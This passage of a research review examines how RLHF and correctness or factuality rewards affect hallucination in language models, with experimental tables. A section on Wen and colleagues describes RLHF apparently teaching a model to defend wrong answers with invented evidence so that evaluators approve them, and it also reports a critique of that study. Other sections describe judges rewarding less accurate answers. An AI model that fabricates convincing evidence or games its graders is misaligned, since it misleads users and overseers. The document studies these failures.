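InstructGPT is also an imperfect test of a reward without a factuality signal. The contractors who ranked its answers considered truthfulness, even if it came second, and were instructed to reward epistemic humility, or openness about what one doesn't know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. So a reward trained on human rankings can favour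 expressions of doubt, unlike the later reward models that scored confident errors above hedged ones.

InstructGPT sometimes invented things even when it hedged. One test question asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and ended by saying there was no hard scientific evidence for any of these theories. The caveat was true, but InstructGPT had made up the experts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the error to the scarcity of questions with false premises in the training data.

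### Lower truthfulness scores in small open models

OpenAI's models were proprietary, so outside researchers could not examine each stage of training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, repeated the procedure on four open models (three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B). They used about 100,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses. One copy then went through PPO and another through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

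Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both algorithms. This is probably a relative drop, since Li and colleagues describe a fall in another test's error rate from 56.8% to about 39% as a 31% improvement. If so, a model that began at 32% accuracy would end at 24%.

Most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The preference data still contributed, because the models were fine-tuned to imitate the responses people had chosen. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score also dipped during supervised fine-tuning, then rose under PPO. Li and colleagues saw no such recovery, but their models were much smaller than the largest InstructGPT, and they used a different version of TruthfulQA.

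They used the multiple-choice version, in which the model picks one of four or five answers, because grading free text takes more work. Accuracy on such a test is a weak proxy for fabrication, which depends on the claims a model makes unprompted and not on which of several given claims it selects. A multiple-choice question about Ilse Marden might offer four possible years for her medal, and a model that didn't know the answer would have to pick one. In a biography, it could omit the year or admit that it doesn't know. The same model might choose the right year on the test but invent her place of death in the biography, a detail the test didn't cover.

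A forced-choice test also gives no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues criticize standard evaluations in general for this, because it rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. When the prompt told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this. A forced-choice test cannot measure that difference because it doesn't let the model abstain.

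Scores on these multiple-choice questions are also harder to interpret for small models. Random guessing gets 20% to 25% of them right, so a weak model has little accuracy to lose. If its score does drop, part of the drop may reflect lost skill at picking answers from a list rather than lost knowledge. Training on open-ended conversation could weaken that skill without making the model's own statements less true.

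### Two ways that ordinary alignment encourages false claims

In *FLAME* (NeurIPS 2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues measured fabrication in free text and looked for its causes in both stages of training. In the supervised stage, they blame training on answers that contain facts the model doesn't know. For example, a contractor who writes in a training answer that Marden was born in Trieste in 1921 may have looked it up. If the model didn't learn that fact in pretraining, imitating the answer mainly teaches it to state a birthplace and a year whether or not it knows them. In the reinforcement learning stage, they blame a reward that favours longer and more detailed responses.

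Lin and colleagues tested the first idea on biographies, using Llama-2 7B. The pretrained model wrote one set of training biographies after seeing a few examples. It wrote another set with a search tool that supplied relevant documents, and these biographies were much more accurate. The researchers then trained models on each set and used FActScore to score the biographies those models wrote.

| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
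|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with search | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on search-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, more factual ones preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with search-assisted biographies preferred over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

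In the last row, DPO made the model less accurate, raising the number of wrong claims from 23.7 to 34.9, even though the preferred biographies in its training pairs were more factual on average. The model learned to write like an author with access to documents, which it did not have. When it learned instead from its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, wrong claims fell slightly and correct ones rose.

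This failure applies less directly to PPO and GRPO, which sample responses from the policy itself and so never train it to copy a better-informed writer. Unfamiliar facts can still enter through the earlier supervised stage. They can also enter through the reward model, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

For general instructions, Lin and colleagues used the larger Llama-2 70B. In their standard procedure, they fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human answers, had it rate its own responses to other instructions, and then trained it with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. Their factuality-aware version, FLAME, changes both the fine-tuning and DPO stages.

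1. The model sorts instructions into those that need factual answers, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
2. In supervised training, the human answers stay for the second kind. For factual instructions, the pretrained model writes ten answers of its own, using five similar questions with human answers as a guide.
3. A separate scorer estimates the factual precision of responses to factual instructions, using retrieved text as evidence.
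4. DPO trains on pairs of more and less factual responses, together with the ordinary pairs for following instructions.

FLAME scored 5.6 FActScore points higher on biographies than the standard procedure. It also won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the standard model, so the gain in accuracy did not visibly reduce helpfulness. Other tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that sorting the instructions is the key step.

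FLAME's 5.6-point gain is good evidence that standard alignment left avoidable errors in place. It is weaker evidence for a factuality reward, because FLAME also replaced the human answers in the supervised stage, and the gain reflects both changes. FLAME also used the scorer to choose training pairs, not as a weighted term in a reinforcement learning objective. FActScore was measured on biographies and AlpacaEval on general instructions, so the two results don't show whether the AlpacaEval judge would have detected the improvement in factual accuracy.

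### People who approve wrong answers

A reward based on human judgements includes people's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. One reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbots, and another on human judgements of such arguments. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

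The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and 10 students experienced in programming to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the story available, or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF |
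|---|---|---|
| General preferences, story questions | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Task-specific judgements, story questions | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Two simple tests, programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two options. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward. The evaluators' comments suggest this happened because the model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence after RLHF. Preference training therefore appeared to teach fabrication in this setting.

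Later work has weakened that conclusion considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000, so it usually lacked the passage it needed. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story. It therefore could not distinguish real evidence from invented evidence, and the policy could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

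Hiding the story from the reward model might be defensible as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long document either. That defense is weaker for hiding the story from the policy, because a model in ordinary use normally has the text it answers questions about.

Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the general preference reward and found no support for the original claims. In the corrected run, accuracy rose with the reward. That run also used a newer model that reasoned before answering, so restoring the story was not the only change. When they hid the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but unlike in the original run, it did not fall as the reward rose.

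The correction gives some support to emergence, because a reward model trained on general preferences, with no factuality term, improved accuracy once it and the policy could both read the evidence. However, accuracy was measured by the choice between two answers, not by the truth of the supporting arguments. The reviewers also did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the programming experiment. Truncation was milder in that experiment, cutting off about 30% of the problem descriptions, so its original approval figures may be more reliable, but they concern faulty code rather than invented facts.

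### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Comparing a finished model with the pretrained model it started from can show that the whole training procedure reduced fabrication on the tasks tested, as it did for InstructGPT. Comparing it with the supervised model narrows the cause to the reinforcement learning stage. Even then, the difference reflects everything that stage changed, including answer length and the mix of prompts as well as the content of the reward.

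Neither comparison can establish whether a factuality term was necessary. If fabrication falls without one, it might have fallen further with one, and if it rises, a better general reward might have prevented the rise as effectively as a separate term. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, but this leaves the same uncertainty because successive models can differ in pretraining, size and post-training all at once. To isolate the term's effect, a developer has to train two copies of the same supervised model on the same prompts, add the factuality term to only one copy's reward, and count both correct and false claims in each copy's output.

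## Does rewarding correct answers reduce hallucination?

A correctness reward is 1 when a response matches a known right answer and 0 when it doesn't. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and code, but it works for any question with a short known answer. General judges and human raters can favor a persuasive wrong answer over a clumsy one, but a correctness reward gives both 0. Its weakness is that it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

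Suppose the policy gives eight responses when asked what year Ilse Marden received the Hallam Medal. One gives the right year, five give wrong years and two abstain. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average reward is 0.125, and GRPO assigns an advantage of +2.65 to the right answer and −0.38 to each of the other seven responses. The update therefore discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer. If none of the eight had been right, they would all have scored 0, and the update would not have discouraged any of them.

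Correctness training can therefore push hallucination in two opposite directions. If $c$, $w$ and $a$ are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then

$$w = 1 - c - a .$$

Better recall or reasoning raises $c$, which lowers $w$, but abstaining less often lowers $a$, which raises $w$. If a model goes from 30% right, 40% wrong and 30% abstentions to 40% right, 60% wrong and no abstentions, it is more accurate but gives 50% more wrong answers.

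### Recalling facts the model rarely produced

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. The researchers used GRPO to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The models had to reply with a single entity, such as a name, without reasoning first. A larger open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each reply with the reference answer and scored it 1 or 0. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every test question they found that asked for the same fact as a training question.

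The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Across all twelve combinations, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting model. Other ways of using the same questions helped much less. On Natural Questions, Llama reached 29.5% after training on the reference answers, 30.5% after DPO and 36.7% after repeated training on its own correct answers. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the starting model added little. Larger models also improved, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

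Since the test facts were absent from the training questions, the models must have learned many of them earlier. To check this, Yang and colleagues took the questions each untrained model had got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each. When the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, training fixed about 52% of the errors. When it never appeared, training still fixed 6% to 13%. Given 256 attempts per question, the untrained models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Training mostly turned answers that the models had rarely produced into their most likely answers.

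The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone recovered about 83% of the full gain. The policy eventually produced some of these answers during training, and a single right answer in a group of wrong ones gets a large advantage, as in the medal example. But SimpleQA's questions are so hard for small models that right answers were too rare to reinforce.

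The same judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, so the researchers compared its labels with human ones on 100 replies from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted a wrong reply, but it rejected 11 correct ones from before training and 5 from after. Accuracy therefore rose from 56% to 64% by the human labels and from 45% to 59% by the judge's. The samples are small, but part of the measured gain may come from replies becoming easier to grade.

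These results support rewarding truth more than they support the idea that factuality emerges without its own reward, because the reward was a factuality signal. The experiment also didn't test abstention, because the prompt required an entity as the answer and the researchers didn't count refusals. After training, Llama still got more than half of Natural Questions wrong, and the prompt gave it no way to mark uncertain answers.

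### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train them with correctness rewards on mathematics and code, so any change in how often the models invent facts about people or events is a side effect.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model. Two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled, meaning they had learned by imitating reasoning written by R1. Li and Ng found that the reasoning models hallucinated far more on three tests.

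*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and concluded that the answer depends on how the models are trained.

- Four models with supervised training on long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning beat their ordinary counterparts on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points.
- Three models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy in five of six comparisons. The worst, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, against 45.4% for its starting model.
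- Five models with only the supervised stage, mostly distilled ones, lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points when averaged over the two tests.

Both groups of researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1, and they got opposite results. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Task | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Answer questions that invite misconceptions | 53.0 | 45.2 |
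| HaluEval (Li and Ng) | Pick the factual one of two answers | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Answer questions in Chinese | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Recall a hard fact | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Recall a trivia fact | 76.8 | 79.0 |

The training recipe can't explain this disagreement, because every row compares the same two models. Differences between the tasks are a better explanation. R1 may be better than V3 at retrieving hard facts but worse at resisting misconceptions or judging someone else's answer. The metric matters too, because Yao and colleagues report accuracy without counting abstentions. R1 could have gained 4.7 points on SimpleQA by guessing where V3 abstained, which might also have raised its share of wrong answers.

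The two studies mostly agree on distillation. In Li and Ng's tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.7% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A distilled model copies the reasoning of a larger model without having all of its knowledge. Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained their model on biographies written with a search tool.

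The evidence about reinforcement learning itself is more limited. In Li and Ng's results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scores higher than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three tests, for example by 62.4% to 59.0% on TruthfulQA, which goes against their general conclusion. However, Yao and colleagues mention that OpenAI observed more hallucination in o3 than in o1, although o3 is more capable.

Some of the scores probably measure something other than hallucination. HaluEval offers two answers, so a model that guessed at random would score about 50%. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.6%, so it must have favoured the wrong option or often failed to give a valid choice.

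Yao and colleagues found a related problem they call flaw repetition, in which a model keeps returning to the same faulty thought and may never reach an answer. It occurred in 14.7% of the TriviaQA errors made by DeepMath-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. They count endless repetition as a wrong answer when measuring accuracy, though it states no false fact. Even if the model never reached an answer in any of those cases, they would account for less than 10 of the 20 points it lost on TriviaQA. In a smaller share of errors, the model's final answer didn't match its reasoning. When asked who founded a jazz group, one distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but answered Fred Hager.

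They also tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. They asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of responses that gave its most common answer as its confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for one model with the full recipe than for its base model (0.120 against 0.146). It was larger for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.042, and for two models with only supervised training. A second experiment tried to predict errors from the models' internal activations, but its results are harder to trust. Nine of its ten reported figures are identical to the models' plain TriviaQA accuracy, which is the score a predictor would get by always guessing "correct".

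Neither study trained the models it compared. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, which tests the effect of reasoning at answer time, not the effect of the reward. They say that a proper test needs control over data, training steps and settings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both studies and treats the effect of the full training recipe as unsettled.

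### Why might correctness training add false claims?

Li and Ng propose three mechanisms. The first is noise. If the policy has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, a simple policy-gradient method learns something only from that share of its attempts. The spread of its updates, relative to their average size, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} ,$$

which equals 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. Learning on hard questions is therefore erratic. Secondly, they argue that the policy has to keep its responses varied in order to find right answers, and varied responses include more inventions. Their third point concerns a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. It scores 0 every time and never gets an update away from that answer.

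The last argument explains why correctness training can leave old hallucinations in place, but not why it would create new ones. The argument about variety conflicts with findings in Hu and colleagues' survey that basic reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied. The analysis also treats every response as right or wrong, so it leaves out the simplest mechanism, which is that the model never gets a reward for abstaining.

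Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested that mechanism directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They built a set of mathematics problems, SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), that are ambiguous or lack the information needed for a solution. An invented example is asking how far a train has travelled after three hours without giving its speed. A careful model should say that the problem has no definite answer. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models refused such problems by more than 80%, and the models confidently made up answers instead. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax.

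Their remedy changes the training problems without adding a factuality term to the reward. When SUM problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other math problems and to factual questions.

A little arithmetic suggests why so few problems can be enough. Assume that the reward pays 1 for refusing an unanswerable problem and 1 for solving an answerable one. If the policy thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability $q$, and would solve it with probability $p$ otherwise, attempting it pays more than refusing when

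$$(1-q)\,p > q .$$

A policy that can't tell the two kinds apart has $q = 0.1$ for every problem, so it should attempt anything it has more than an 11% chance of solving. But if it finds while reasoning that the speed is missing, $q$ rises, and above 0.5 refusing always has the higher expected reward. The mixture therefore rewards the policy for checking whether a problem can be solved. This fits Shi and colleagues' observation that the models learned to use their reasoning to assess their own uncertainty.

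The transfer to factual questions is more surprising. The question of where Marden was born has a definite answer, but the model may not know it. Noticing that a mathematics problem lacks a premise is a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a fact, so the remedy may work less well for obscure facts than for defective questions.

### Less precise long answers that judges prefer

A model chooses how many claims to make in a long answer, whereas a short question tests only one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. An automatic claim checker scored the responses, and GPT-4o compared each reasoning model's responses with its counterpart's.

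| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

QwQ made about a quarter more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B. Dividing each model's supported claims by its precision gives a rough total, which implies that QwQ made about 44 unsupported claims per response and Qwen2.5-32B about 21. R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 and more unsupported ones. So the model that recalled more short facts in Yao and colleagues' tests was less reliable in open-ended responses.

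The judge, GPT-4o, nevertheless preferred both reasoning models. The contrast was sharpest on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B averaged almost the same number of supported claims, 8.8 and 8.9, but QwQ's precision was 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's responses in 75.7% of comparisons. A reward based on such a judge would have reinforced the less accurate model's style. No human checked the claims or the preferences, but errors in claim extraction could produce the precision gap only if they affected the reasoning models more.

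Newer models still hallucinate often. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, in which an early mistake can carry over into later turns. It counts a claim as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails a grounding check. Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper calls a frontier model, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Reasoning effort also significantly affected the rate.

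*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against controlled reference worlds, where reasoning appears to reduce hallucination slightly. On the hardest tasks in its grid environment, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated at a rate of 17.8% in what seems to be its thinking mode and 19.5% in its ordinary mode. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 17.9% and 20.0%. These comparisons concern thinking at answer time, and we can't use them to determine which training rewards produced the remaining errors because the developers' full reward designs aren't public.

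### Rewarding true statements inside the reasoning

A correct final answer can follow from false reasoning, and a correctness reward then reinforces the false steps along with the answer. When Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, they traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Their method, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization), adds a factuality term for those steps. A separate checking model compares each sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

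$$R = R_{answer} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{fact}(z_j),$$

where $R_{answer}$ is the usual 1 or 0.

FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If the whole response has advantage $A$, each token in sentence $z_j$ gets

$$\hat A = \begin{cases} -A & \text{if } A \text{ and } R_{fact}(z_j) \text{ have opposite signs,}\\ \;\;\,A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy names Marden's dam correctly but gives the wrong year, 1971, for her medal. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce both claims. FSPO gives the sentence with the wrong year a negative advantage and leaves the rest of the response with its positive one. It also reinforces a true sentence in a failed response, even if that sentence has nothing to do with the question.

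Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on grade-school mathematics. The starting model had neither the factuality term nor ordinary correctness training, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Li and Ng's ablation compares GRPO with the correctness reward alone, GRPO with the summed reward, and full FSPO. On both HaluEval and a harder mathematics test, FSPO's training curve stayed above the other two. Because FSPO beat the version with the summed reward, the sentence-level adjustment seems to matter in addition to the extra reward term. Li and Ng give only curves for this comparison, without final scores. In HaluEval, the model chooses between two supplied answers, so the ablation is better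 evidence of improved judgement than of fewer fabrications in the model's own writing.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also reward factual reasoning, and their ablation reports the share of wrong answers directly. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into $M$ atomic facts and checks each one against retrieved knowledge. The factuality part of the reward is the supported share,

$$r_{fact} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v(f_j),$$

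where $v(f_j)$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise, and $r_{fact}$ is 0 if the reasoning contains no facts. The total is

$$R = r_{format} + r_{correct} + r_{fact} .$$

The format part of the reward is +1 or −1. The correctness part is +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining, and −1 for a wrong answer.

Ren and colleagues trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different parts of this reward and tested each version on 300 SimpleQA questions and 300 from a Chinese counterpart. In the table, the share of right answers is 100% minus the shares of wrong answers and abstentions.

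| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong / abstained / right (%) | ChineseSimpleQA: wrong / abstained / right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0 / 24.0 / 2.0 | 74.3 / 20.0 / 5.7 |
| Format + factuality | 80.7 / 17.3 / 2.0 | 75.3 / 17.3 / 7.3 |
| Format + correctness | 60.7 / 37.3 / 2.0 | 41.0 / 55.0 / 4.0 |
| All three | 57.7 / 40.7 / 1.7 | 58.3 / 35.0 / 6.7 |
| All three, abstention scored −1 | 78.7 / 20.3 / 1.0 | 84.3 / 8.7 / 7.0 |

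The full reward cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from 74.0% to 57.7%, but the share of right answers barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. The last row confirms this, because most of the benefit disappeared when abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer. With that reward, the abstention rate rose early in training and then fell as the policy went back to guessing.

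The factuality reward did not produce the improvement. Adding it to the format reward alone raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 6.7 percentage points. Adding it to the format and correctness rewards lowered that share by 3 points, which is nine questions out of 300 and well within chance variation. On the Chinese questions, the share of wrong answers was 17.3 points lower without the factuality reward, though there were also fewer right answers.

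One possible reason is that $r_{fact}$ scores the reasoning, not the answer. A policy that states true background facts and then guesses can still get most of the reward, while one that abstains without stating any facts gets none. This would explain why abstentions fell when factuality was the only addition. Ren and colleagues tested only one weight for the factuality reward, so the ablation doesn't rule out a benefit at other weights.

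The sampling method changed the results as much as some of the rewards did. The untrained model gave wrong answers to 78.0% of SimpleQA questions when it always chose its most probable next token. The rate was 62.5% when it chose tokens with some randomness and the results were averaged over five attempts. Under the second method, the full reward still lowered wrong answers to 48.3%, and right answers again stayed at about 3%.

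## What happens when a factuality term is added to a general quality reward?

Four experiments each trained several copies of one model, changing only the reward. Copies fabricated less when the reward checked whether claims were true or supported. But this was partly because they made fewer claims, and the rewards used for comparison were often poor measures of general quality.

### What a fair test needs

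A fair test trains copies of one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on a general quality reward, a factuality reward, and both together. The quality-only run shows whether fabrication falls without a factuality signal, and comparing it with the combined run shows the effect of adding the factuality term. The factuality-only run shows what the model loses when nothing rewards quality. Researchers also have to score the starting checkpoint, because a factuality term might only undo damage that the quality reward causes.

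All runs should use the same prompts and sample the same number of responses with the same settings. Otherwise a run might improve because it saw more factual questions or made more attempts at each. The training budget should match too. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with a published method for a tenth of the original steps. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The original work had reported gains in both. Amatya and colleagues attribute their result to the small budget, not to the method.

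Two runs with the same number of steps can change the model by different amounts. If a policy earns an all-or-nothing reward 10% of the time, all eight responses in a group fail about 43% of the time, which provides no learning signal for GRPO. Scores from 0 to 10 would rarely all tie. The all-or-nothing run could therefore keep more of the starting model's skills just because it changed the model less. Comparing checkpoints at a similar KL divergence from the starting model rules out this explanation.

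The runs also need to produce similar numbers of claims, or the counts should at least be published, because a policy can lower its hallucination rate by saying less. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which computes its reward from a model's internal activations, reports KL divergence and the number of claims alongside the reduction in hallucination.

The judge that evaluates the models should be different from the one used to train them, since a policy may learn which errors a particular judge misses. Evaluations should also report abstentions in a separate column. Amatya and colleagues found that the released KnowRL model, which was trained with a reward for abstaining, declines to answer most SimpleQA questions. Its published metric excludes refusals, so the score rises automatically as the model refuses more.

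None of the four experiments meets all of these conditions, but each meets some of them.

### Five rewards on the same prompts

Wang and colleagues come closest to the three-way design. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came with a document, and half were open requests from real chatbot conversations. For each model, only the reward differed between runs.

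GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist for every prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B merged the two into one list of at most 25 points. During training, an LLM judge labelled each factual sentence in a response as supported, unsupported or contradictory, and marked each checklist point as covered or missing. The rewards combine four quantities:

- $G$ is 1 if the response has no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise.
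- $C$ is the coverage score, from 0 to 1, in which required points count for up to 0.8.
- $F$ is the number of supported sentences.
- $R_{rel}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one that the untrained model wrote earlier. The judge's instructions tell it not to focus on factuality.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Grounding with generic proxies | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1R_{rel}$ |
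| Grounding and coverage | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R_{rel}$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |

The proxies reward detail and general preference without specifying what a good answer should contain. Wang and colleagues adapted them from the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

The biographies of Ilse Marden show how these rewards differ. Suppose all five points in her record are required, and a fourth answer correctly states only those five points, in two sentences. Suppose also that only this answer and the full one with two hallucinations win the relevance comparison.

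| Answer | Grounding only | With proxies | Grounding and coverage | With relevance | Coverage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Full, with two hallucinations | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Short | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Padded | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Grounding alone gives the complete answer no advantage over the short one, and the proxies rank the padded answer first. Coverage alone ranks the answers sensibly but does not penalize invented claims outside the checklist. If the complete answer also claimed that Marden died in Vienna, it would still score 0.80. With grounding added to coverage, that false claim would lower the answer's score from 0.90 to 0.40.

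Because $G$ is all-or-nothing, once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, adding another does not lower $G$ further. The grounding term therefore discourages errors most in answers that have almost no errors.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on four sets of factual prompts and averaged the labels of two judges. They also tested them on CL-bench, which scores answers to context-based tasks against checklists, and on creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 compared each response with a fixed baseline. "Clean" answers are those with $G = 1$, and "claims" are factual sentences. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

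| Reward | Clean answers (%) | Coverage (%) | Claims | CL-bench (%) | Creative-writing win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Grounding only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Grounding with proxies | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Grounding and coverage | 25.8 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
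| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 37.6 |

Comparing the coverage-only reward with the reward for grounding and coverage gives the cleanest estimate of the grounding term's effect. Halving the weight on $C$ makes little difference by itself, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Adding $G$ raised the share of clean answers from 9.7% to 25.8% and lowered coverage from 54.6% to 48.0%. In the DeepSeek model, it raised the share of clean answers from 14.9% to 49.9% and lowered coverage from 52.8% to 45.7%.

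The relevance term mostly helped with creative writing, where it raised Qwen's win rate from 18.0% to 29.2%. The combined reward with this term was the only reward that beat the untrained model on clean answers, CL-bench and creative writing for both Qwen and DeepSeek. Coverage alone still did better than the combined reward on creative writing for Qwen. DeepSeek's win rate on creative writing never exceeded 5.8%, so the differences between rewards mean little there.

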